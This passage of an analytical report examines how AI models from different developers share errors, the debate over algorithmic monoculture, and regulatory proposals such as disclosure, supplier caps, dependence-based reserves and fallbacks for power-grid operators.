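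Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that can write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, through five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the same kind of 200-case trial and were then tested on a million random cases, where 27 made no errors.

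Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened about 115 times. The ratio between these counts, 3.7, understates how closely the failures were linked, because a case counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The published counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 programs that ever failed did so on exactly the same inputs. Those 16 included programs in all three languages and from more than one agent system.

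The most common fault was again geometric. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A buyer who chose a different developer and a different language for its second program could still have received the same error.

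Changing the agent system made shared failures somewhat less common. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on identical inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

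Voting did little about the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably contained at least two programs with the same fault. Had failures been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million cases instead of 131. (The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs and each group contains three of them, so its share of the 115 expected joint failures is 115 × 3/1,128.)

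These measurements come from real programs, but they cover only one small and unusually geometric task, with one attempt for each combination of agent system, model and language. A few failures came from ambiguous wording in the specification, so it is debatable whether those programs were wrong.

### How much of the promised gain voting delivers

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems from programming contests, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then formed groups of three and five from the rest and let the majority decide. They calculated how much of the possible improvement each group achieved:

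share of gain = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

With five programs, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. These figures imply that independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95. The percentage was almost the same with three programs.

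| Composition of the group | Share of gain, three programs | Share of gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two or more styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models therefore helped more than changing the language or the instructions, but the benefit depended heavily on which models were paired. With five programs, the best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. One pairing of two weak models had a negative share, meaning that voting made it less reliable than its average member. Both pairings would satisfy a rule that only required different models.

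No combination in the study was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 on its own and 0.97 when paired with GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest pairing. Diversity can still be useful, since a buyer may not know in advance which model is best for its task, but adding a second model can lower reliability as well as raise it.

Programs that failed in different ways sometimes had the same fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most shared an underlying flaw. These programs used totals such as a grid's dimensions to judge whether values on the grid were connected, and ignored how the values were arranged. An operator that found little overlap between two tools' past errors could miss a weakness they share.

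Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary cases. Part of this difference comes from the number of tests. Nogueira and colleagues used about twice as many edge cases as ordinary ones, and their score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

The 0.44 figure was also measured, but it is a poor guess for any particular grid tool. The researchers left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and they did not test the largest models. Like the exam studies, this one counted answers only as right or wrong.

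### Different models reading the same evidence

Both programming studies gave every program correct inputs, whereas the simulation by He and Yu examined what happens when the inputs are wrong. In one of their examples, three reviewers vote on whether to delete a copy of a database. The copy is still in use, but a faulty monitor shows it as idle. The simulation varied whether the reviewers were copies of one model and whether they all relied on the faulty evidence.

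| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe approvals when two of three must agree | Unsafe approvals when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Same faulty source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models | Same faulty source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model | Separate sources, one faulty | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models | Separate sources, one faulty | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Changing the models made almost no difference, but giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence cut unsafe approvals by a factor of more than 14. It also raised the share of cases in which the reviewers disagreed from 26% to 91%, and those disagreements would give staff a reason to investigate.

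However, this is a programmed simulation, and no AI model took part in it. He and Yu chose the probability that faulty evidence would mislead a reviewer, and the reviewers who saw it then erred independently. If that probability is 90%, the expected rate of unsafe approvals is 97.2% when two of three reviewers must agree and 72.9% when all three must, close to the figures in the table. "Different models" was in effect only a label, so the simulation cannot show whether a real second model would have noticed a problem with the monitor. The comparison also left out faults in the model itself. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but have published no results from them.

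The simulation is still a useful worked example of a gap in rules about suppliers, which would not stop several companies from using the same faulty data. A rule about data sources would address that problem, but not a mistake in a model the companies share.

### Tools built on related models

Choi and colleagues measured how much tools still differ when they are built on related models. Their medical-imaging tools resemble many commercial AI products in how they are built. The researchers took 11 publicly available image models, left each one unchanged, and trained a small final layer on top of it to outline a structure such as a polyp or a brain tumour. They repeated the training four times for each model from different random starting points, then compared how well the tools did on each image.

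Scores from tools built on the same model, or on two sizes of a model from one release, had an average correlation of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. For other pairs, the range was 0.23 to 0.68. In a larger set of 17 models, correlations were 0.40 to 0.75 between different models from the same family and 0.19 to 0.65 between models from different families. A rule that counted two models from the same family as fully separate would therefore overstate the protection they give.

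The sets of four different models described earlier were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones. By the formula for the effective number, these figures imply failure correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. A diversity requirement could therefore provide a lot of protection on one task and little on another. The study counted roughly the worst third of all results as failures, so its findings apply more to routine poor performance than to rare, serious errors.

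Further training on an operator's own records may not make its tool different enough from a neighbour's, though a vendor might argue that it does. In tests by Choi and colleagues, such training narrowed the gap in correlation between tools that shared an upstream model and tools that did not. But tools built on different models sometimes became more alike, and the effective number did not consistently rise. An operator that customises a shared model would have to compare the customised model's errors with those of its neighbours' models before counting it as separate.

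## Whether sharing one accurate model is worse than using several

Giving each operator a different model makes the operators only partly independent, because different models share many of their errors. It can also reduce accuracy, because some operators have to give up the best model. Researchers have debated this trade-off in work on algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Picking on the Same Person* that when decision-makers share data or models, the same people may get bad outcomes from all of them. Most of the arguments are about hiring and lending, and only some apply to power grids.

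### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms, each hiring one person. Neither firm can see how good the candidates are, so each ranks them using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The two evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

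If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the next candidate on the same list. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates, which might pick out a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

The theorem has two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better on average than the second. The other is that the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for evaluators of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if they both used their own evaluators.

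In one example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. For each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order, a firm's own evaluator is half as likely to produce that ranking, and the algorithm is 0.46 times as likely. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
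|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, when it would have gotten 1.241 if neither had adopted it.

That is a loss of about half a percent, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are mostly small. In one, three firms each get 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. In a case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one.

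Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that letting firms choose for themselves loses at most half the total value of the best arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This result assumes that every source is at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If there is no restriction on how misleading sources can be, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

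### The case for the defence

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

They start with the complaint that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. When firms share a ranking, a candidate whom one firm narrowly passes over is next in line at another. If two firms each hire one of three candidates using random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They concede that the reply fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed mark, and that it fails for film awards, since one actor can win them all.

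Another worry is that a single algorithm may give people less control over their prospects or be too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan think these considerations can count for or against using a single algorithm. They accept that a crude shared algorithm may be easy to game, because everyone can target the same one.

Hedden and Raghavan take the "wisdom of crowds" argument more seriously. Several algorithms with independent errors contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality, so firms that use them will collectively make better choices. But real algorithms make many of the same errors, which reduces the advantage. A firm that could profit from an independent opinion can also get one. Alternatively, all the firms could share an ensemble, a single algorithm that averages many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms sharing an ensemble hired the best people, firms with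 separate algorithms came close behind, and firms sharing one ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building the ensemble may be impractical, because someone would have to repeat the work behind every algorithm in it.

A good ensemble also needs models that make different errors. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned to combine language models' answers gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others'. A model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how much its errors differed and almost none with its individual performance.

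Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling the objection that sharing one set of recommendations can reduce exploration. If everyone follows the same recommendations, a good option that starts with a run of bad luck may never get another try. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share information are more likely to find the better of two options. They reply that large platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that people's varied tastes produce some exploration anyway.

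### What applies to a power grid

The defence against exclusion depends on there being a fixed number of jobs, with one person per job. The number of grid errors is not fixed, so five operators can all underestimate demand on the same evening, and one operator's mistake does not make another's less likely. In this respect a grid is more like the film awards than the job market. Hedden and Raghavan leave fields with a different structure, such as medicine and criminal justice, to future work.

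The limit on the damage from free choice doesn't carry over to grids either, because it applies to the total value of the people hired. In that model, the loss from two bad hires is the sum of the losses from each. On a grid, two errors together may do more harm than that, because the second may exhaust the reserve.

Exploration matters less for forecasting than for hiring. A firm never learns how well a rejected candidate would have worked, but a grid operator can check every forecast against measured demand once the day is over, including forecasts it ignored. Comparing models this way requires someone to have run more than one.

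Sharing an ensemble would help, since it should be wrong less often. But its remaining errors would still affect every operator at once, so it would make the shared model more accurate without making the operators independent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's mechanism applies most directly when operators compete for something limited, such as a neighbour's spare power. A freight simulation suggests that using different models may do little to spread out demand. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents book loads with 20 trucking companies for 30 simulated days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same company. Dividing the agents among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clearly detectable effect on the concentration of bookings, but showing the agents each company's remaining capacity cut it by a third. These results would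 probably also hold for grid operators that all count on the same imports.

### Five operators, one model or several

The comparison is mostly arithmetic for errors that use up a common reserve. Suppose five operators can either share a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time or use five separate models that are each wrong 1% of the time. When the shared model is wrong, it is wrong for all five operators. The last column uses a beta factor of 50%.

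| | One shared model | Five separate models, independent | Five separate models, half of errors from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of operators wrong | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least one wrong | 0.50% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Two or more wrong | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.52% |
| All five wrong | 0.50% | almost never | 0.50% |

The shared model is better if harm grows steadily with the number of operators that are wrong, because it halves that number. Harm grows this way when, for example, errors only make each operator pay more for replacement power. The shared model is better still if a single operator's error is enough to cut off customers.

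The answer changes if the group can absorb one operator's error but not two. Five independent models then cause a shortage about a fifth as often as the shared model does. With the 50% beta factor, this advantage disappears because common causes alone hit all five operators as often as the shared model would, and separate errors can cause more shortages.

With these error rates, separate models are less likely to make two or more errors only if their beta factor is below about 47%. That limit depends heavily on how much accuracy the operators give up by not sharing a model. If the separate models were wrong 0.6% of the time instead of 1%, the limit would rise to about 83%.

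It is hard to say which side real tools fall on. When errors are rare, the beta factor is roughly equal to the correlation between two models' errors. With the correlations from Chen's exam tests (0.42 between different models and 0.80 between attempts by one model), two or more of the five operators would be wrong 0.45% of the time with separate models and 0.40% with the shared one. Exam results are a poor guide to grid tools, but these two figures are so close that a small change in accuracy or correlation could reverse their order.

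Harm can also grow faster than the number of errors without jumping suddenly at a threshold. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) measures the cost of bank failures as the number of failed banks raised to a power, S. If S is 1, five failures together cost as much as five separate ones, and if S is 2, they cost five times as much. In the five-operator example, the shared model does less expected harm than independent models if S is below about 1.4 and more if S is higher (2.4 times as much at S = 2). If half of the separate models' errors have a common cause, the shared model does less harm for any S of 1 or more.

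Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, works out a similar trade-off for farms, with harm that grows with the square of their combined error. For a large number of farms, moving some of them from the best model to the second-best reduces total harm if

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two models' average squared errors, and ρ is the share of a model's squared error that is common to all its users. The weight λ is how much the farms' combined error matters relative to each farm's own. If the second model's squared error is 10% larger and a quarter of the error is common, λ only has to exceed 0.2 to justify the move. But this assumes that the two models' common errors are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the threshold roughly doubles, and if it is above about 0.95, no value of λ justifies the move.

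Belgaid applied the model to benchmark results for five Moroccan cereal crops, allowing the farms' average squared error to rise by no more than 10%. In the best mix, 57% to 92% of farms used the most accurate model, depending on the crop, and the modelled harm fell by 11% to 42%. With a correlation of 0.5, it fell by only 1% to 16%. These figures depend on assumed values of λ and ρ, but they suggest that a group might get some of the benefit of using several models by moving only a minority of its members off the most accurate one.

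A partial split can backfire, however, when harm rises sharply once a certain number of operators are wrong. Suppose three operators use one model and two use another, and each model is independently wrong 0.5% of the time. If either model fails, at least two operators are wrong. This happens 1.0% of the time, twice as often as when all five share one model. The split is worthwhile only if the group can tolerate three wrong operators, because four or more would be wrong in only one case in 40,000.

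For demand forecasts, the size of the combined error matters more than the number of operators that are wrong. If five operators share a model, they might all have identical errors. If they instead use separate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, each model's typical error can be 29% larger without increasing the group's combined error. At a correlation of 0.8, it can be only 9% larger.

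### Why operators would choose the same model

An operator considering only its own risk would choose the shared model, because its error rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. The next table shows how the joint risk changes as operators adopt the shared model one by one while the rest keep independent models.

| Operators using the shared model | Two or more operators wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| One | 0.08% |
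| Two | 0.53% |
| Three | 0.51% |
| Four or five | 0.50% |

The second operator to adopt the model causes almost all of the increase, and it might not know that it is the second, since vendors may not disclose their upstream models. Operators that join later do no further harm. Once all five share the model, an operator that leaves doubles its own error rate without reducing the joint risk. That risk would fall only if four left together, so even an operator that cared only about the group would have no reason to leave on its own.

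Banks have a similar problem. A bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its investments widely, but if every bank does so, they all hold the same portfolio and can fail together. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) finds that differences between banks become more valuable when extreme losses are more common than a bell curve would predict. The same may apply to grid operators, since storms and heat waves can produce unusually large forecast errors.

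Hedden and Raghavan expect market forces to limit the problem, because a firm that finds a good candidate everyone else overlooked can hire that person. Grid operators have a weaker version of this incentive. An operator that forecasts correctly may be able to sell power at a high price to neighbours that run short. But it may also have to lend them its reserve, and their customers get much of the benefit of its better forecast.

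### Limits on training models that err differently

Even if the operators agreed to use different models, someone would have to train several accurate models that make different errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far this is possible with only one set of training data. They find that the chance of every model being wrong on the same case depends on where the errors come from.

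Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes a certain kind of ice storm. An archive of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example, in which case it provides no evidence of how such storms affect demand to any model trained on it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, training several models on the same archive cannot remove this need for more data, whatever the training method. The proof covers only a limited number of models, fewer than 50 if each may be wrong at most 1% of the time. Models from five vendors that train on the same archive can therefore all have the same gap.

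Other errors come from chance during training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Training again with different random numbers can produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that all the models are wrong falls exponentially with the number of models. This requires that the training method is fairly accurate on the case and that, with the random numbers held fixed, its answer rarely depends on which data sample it is trained on. The guarantee covers most training samples but not all, and methods this stable can need far more data than ordinary ones.

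A developer could also divide the data and train each model on a different part, which makes the models more independent but less accurate. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong 1% of the time, and five models trained on a fifth of it each are individually wrong 5% of the time. Even if the five models' errors are fully independent, two or more are wrong at once 2.3% of the time, which is more often than the single shared model is wrong. Three or more are wrong at once only 0.12% of the time. Dividing the data would therefore help a group of operators only if it can absorb two errors at once. In practice, the errors would probably not be fully independent.

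Using several tools also helps less if they share an upstream model, as when vendors adapt the same foundation model with their own data. Suppose an upstream model has a one-in-ten chance of a blind spot for a particular kind of case. If it has the blind spot, each tool built on it has an independent 50% chance of being wrong, and otherwise none is wrong. Each tool is then wrong 5% of the time on average. Five tools would all be wrong about three times in ten million if built on five unrelated upstream models, but about three times in a thousand, or 10,000 times as often, if built on the same one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that repeating only the final stage of training cannot generally repair such a blind spot.

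## Proposals to require diversity or independence

Developers decide which models exist, but regulators can influence which ones operators buy, what operators disclose about them, and how much spare capacity operators hold in case the models are wrong at the same time. Few rules of this kind exist for power grids. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues noted that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected standards to lag behind adoption. Financial regulators have done more, because many banks and insurers depend on the same few technology companies.

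### Rules and guidance from finance

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, listed dependence on outside suppliers, including suppliers of pre-trained models, among the ways AI could threaten the whole financial system. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, also lists the widespread use of similar models and training data.

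The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from June, sets out 12 voluntary practices for financial firms, the last of which covers AI from outside suppliers. The final version of 15 October is also voluntary and includes more on outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In its reply to the draft, GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, asked that supervisors not turn the practices into prescriptive demands.

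Two other regimes are binding. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), published on EUR-Lex, covers financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. Britain's regime covers "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. It came into force on 1 January 2025, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's page *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*.

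The table lists seven proposals and the closest existing counterpart to each. A "no" in the last column means there seems to be no published proposal for the grid, so the idea comes from another field.

| Proposal | Closest existing version | Status of that version | Proposed for the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose upstream models | Financial firms record their AI suppliers and supply chains | Voluntary guidance | Partly, in New York's inventory |
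| Limit dependence on one supplier | EU financial firms assess concentration before signing a contract | Law | No |
| Use different models in neighbouring areas | A mix of models for fertiliser advice to farms | Research suggestion | No |
| Hold more reserve where dependence is high | Reserves sized by the largest single loss | Grid standard that doesn't mention AI | No |
| Keep a fallback that uses no shared model | Exit plans, or a return to manual work | EU law and voluntary guidance | Yes, as a suggestion |
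| Stagger updates | Contracts that require notice of changes | Practice at some banks | No |
| Plan and test for a model's failure | Scenario tests that involve suppliers | Law for some suppliers in Britain, and voluntary guidance | No |

In judging a proposal to require diversity or independence, it helps to ask whether the proposal lowers the co-failure rate or only the number of operators that use each supplier. It also helps to ask how much accuracy would be lost, whether an auditor can check the requirement, and who could enforce it.

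Much the same bodies could impose most of these proposals. NERC's standards bind grid companies, so NERC would have to require operators to write any duty on an AI company into their contracts. State commissions can give orders to the utilities they regulate, but only within their own state. Reserve sharing groups can set conditions for their own members. These groups have received little attention as possible regulators of AI, although they would run short of reserves if their members' models failed together.

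### Disclosing upstream models

The FSB's draft guidance recommends that firms record their exposure to outside AI providers and those providers' supply chains. An earlier FSB report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), suggests that regulators count how many firms use each common pre-trained model and identify the features and training data those models share, which would be very close to the census that grid operators lack.

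Financial regulators have made little progress in measuring how much firms rely on the same AI models. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about outside suppliers, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making firms act alike. The British figures are among the best available. In 2024, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. These figures count suppliers and don't show whether two firms use the same model or whether models from different companies make the same mistakes.

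New York could get better information than this with little extra work. Its utilities already have to report their AI systems twice a year, and the state's commission could add the name and version of each upstream model to the form. Because a vendor may buy from another vendor, the reporting duty would have to cover vendors' suppliers too. A DORA provision, reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 29*, requires financial firms to assess whether long or complex chains of subcontractors would stop them, or their regulator, from monitoring the work.

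Disclosure doesn't reduce accuracy. It also doesn't lower the co-failure rate on its own, but the other proposals depend on it. A group needs to know which model each member uses before it can size its reserves to account for a shared model or spread its members across several models.

Auditing the form would be harder than filling it in. According to the FSB draft, large banks often can't see the training data or technical details of the AI they buy. Some ask vendors for standardised fact sheets and read release notes to spot AI features that nobody approved. A regulator could also look for dependence in operating records. The FSB's 2025 report cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. If an operator approved outages more slowly whenever a certain model was unavailable, the operator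 probably depended on that model, even if it hadn't listed it on the form.

The register should probably be confidential, because a public list of which utilities use which model would help an attacker who had found a flaw in one of the models.

### Limits on dependence on one supplier

DORA comes closest to a limit, but it mostly requires firms to think about the problem. Under the provision reproduced in Advisera's *Article 29*, a firm that is about to buy technology for an important function must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would end up with several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the benefits and costs of alternatives, but it can still sign the contract. Because each firm assesses only its own contracts, a hundred banks could each reasonably conclude that the same supplier was the best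 choice.

The Act deals with the combined effect by supervising the suppliers. European authorities designate some as critical and appoint a lead overseer for each, which can inspect the supplier and demand information, with penalty payments for noncompliance. The overseer can also recommend changes and oppose certain contracts. A supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, and the overseer publishes a notice if the explanation is missing or inadequate. National regulators can then require the supplier's financial customers to take further measures. *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the EU designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and that British and European regulators agreed to cooperate on oversight two months later.

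Britain's regulators can set requirements for suppliers directly. HM Treasury (2024) traces the regime to a Bank of England committee's 2021 conclusion that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw the resilience of their services more directly. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These companies now face scenario tests, incident reporting, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes.

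None of the four is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). After the first designations, the committee said that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use expanded, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

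Supervising a supplier can lower the co-failure rate without making its customers more diverse. If five operators share a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time, and better testing halves that, the rate at which all five are wrong halves too. No operator has to give up the most accurate model. Testing is likely to catch outages and faulty updates more easily than errors that appear only in a rare ice storm.

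No grid regulator has powers over AI companies comparable to those in DORA, and legislators may be reluctant to create them. According to DORA's preamble, its oversight system "appears suitable only in the context of this Regulation". FERC and NERC could more easily copy the part of DORA that applies to customers.

A cap on each supplier's share would go further. Suppose a rule bars any supplier from serving more than two of five neighbouring operators, and three suppliers serve two, two and one. Assume also that every model is wrong 0.5% of the time. For illustration only, the last column uses the correlation of 0.42 that Chen found between different models on exams as a beta factor.

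| | One supplier | Three suppliers, independent errors | Three suppliers, 42% of errors from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more operators wrong | 0.50% | 1.00% | 0.79% |
| Three or more operators wrong | 0.50% | 0.007% | 0.21% |

If the region can absorb two wrong forecasts but not three, the cap would cut the risk by a factor of nearly 70 when the suppliers' errors are independent, and by a little more than half when they are partly shared. If the region can absorb only one wrong forecast, the cap raises the risk in both cases. These estimates assume that the second and third suppliers are as accurate as the first.

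A cap is easy to audit if the auditor only counts suppliers, but that count can miss shared dependence because two suppliers can build on the same upstream model. Someone would also have to decide which operators must leave the best supplier.

### Different models in neighbouring areas

A more targeted rule would apply only to operators that rely on each other's reserves. Financial regulators have avoided this kind of rule. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) states that its practices are not meant to influence which AI technology a firm adopts. The closest published idea is probably Belgaid's mix of fertiliser models, in which a minority of farms use a model other than the most accurate one.

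Suppose five operators share the best demand model. Each operator's forecast has a typical error of 200 megawatts, and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8. The typical error of their combined forecast is then 917 megawatts. If two of the operators switch to a second model with a typical error of 220 megawatts, the new combined error depends on how closely the two models' errors are correlated.

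| Correlation between the two models' errors | Typical error of the combined forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 835 MW | 9% lower |
| 0.6 | 896 MW | 2% lower |
| 0.7 | 925 MW | 1% higher |

All three cases would satisfy a rule requiring at least two models. In the last case, the operators would have paid for a less accurate model and gained nothing. The break-even correlation in this example is about 0.67.

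Regulators should be wary of assuming, without measuring, that models from different suppliers behave differently. In the market experiment by Ross and colleagues, the average capability of a pair of models explained around half of the variation in how alike they behaved, so two highly capable models from rival companies may still make many of the same errors.

A better rule would limit the combined error and let the members meet that limit however they like. An auditor could check compliance using past forecasts and measured demand, which operators already have. The check would work much less well for rare errors.

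Shared weaknesses to attack need a separate test. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose counting the fewest distinct malicious inputs that would together fool a given share of a group of models, then dividing by the number of models. For ten models and 80% coverage, the score is 0.1 if one input fools eight of them and 0.8 if each model needs its own input. In a trial with programs that read handwritten digits, the researchers trained 20 varied models on one "teacher" model's answers. It then took fewer distinct inputs to fool most of the group, but each model on its own was about as hard to fool as before, so an auditor testing them one at a time would have noticed almost nothing.

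The method assumes access to a model's internal workings, which vendors rarely give to outsiders. Its search for malicious inputs also isn't exhaustive, so the group may be weaker than its score suggests. An auditor could therefore use the method to show that a group is fragile, but not to certify that the group is safe.

### Reserves that reflect dependence

A reserve sharing group could let its members choose their own models and charge them for the effects of their choices. The current standard bases contingency reserve on the largest single loss and does not account for forecast errors or for which operators share a model.

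One way to divide up a reserve for forecast errors is by how much each operator's errors add to the group's:

operator's share = covariance of its error with the group's total error / variance of the group's total error

The shares add up to 100%. An operator gets a larger share the more its errors tend to come when the other operators are also short.

Suppose the same five operators together hold reserves equal to twice the typical error of their combined forecast. With one shared model, they need 1,833 megawatts, or 367 each. One operator then switches to the less accurate second model.

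| | All share one model | One switches, correlation 0.4 | One switches, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's reserve | 1,833 MW | 1,713 MW | 1,832 MW |
| Reserve from the operator that switches | 367 MW | 277 MW | 375 MW |
| Reserve from each of the others | 367 MW | 359 MW | 364 MW |

If the second model's errors really are different, the operator that switches to it cuts its own obligation by about a quarter, even though that model is less accurate. If they aren't, its obligation rises slightly. A formula based only on each operator's accuracy would set its obligation 10% higher than its neighbours' in both cases.

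This proposal partly solves the problem that no operator acting alone has a reason to leave a shared model. A group of operators could adopt it by agreement. It reduces accuracy only if members choose to give some up, it works without disclosure, and it also covers errors from shared weather data.

The formula relies on past errors, so it would lag whenever members changed models. A group could add a fixed amount for each member that uses the same upstream model, but for now the amount would be a guess. Western regulators have just retired a larger reserve requirement because no study had shown that it helped, so they would probably want evidence before accepting another.

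### Fallbacks that use no shared model

Fallbacks have the widest support of any of these proposals. DORA calls for exit plans in contracts for important functions, with a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the customer switches to another or brings the work in-house. The FSB draft recommends exit strategies for important and high-risk uses of AI, such as an alternative provider or the ability to continue the service manually. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial firms to ensure that they could recover from disruption and that their critical suppliers were resilient, according to an FSB press notice (2026). For the grid, Stewart and colleagues suggest that uses with serious consequences, such as automatic protection, may need a fallback and a manual mode.

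A transition period would have helped little in June 2026, when Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5 within hours. Operators need to have a fallback ready beforehand, and neighbouring operators shouldn't all plan to switch to the same second model.

One option is an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own computers. The FSB's 2025 report notes that such models can reduce dependence on particular providers. No provider can withdraw or update a copy that an operator already holds. Copies of one open model still make the same mistakes everywhere, so this option protects against outages but not shared errors. Conventional software or trained staff would give more protection.

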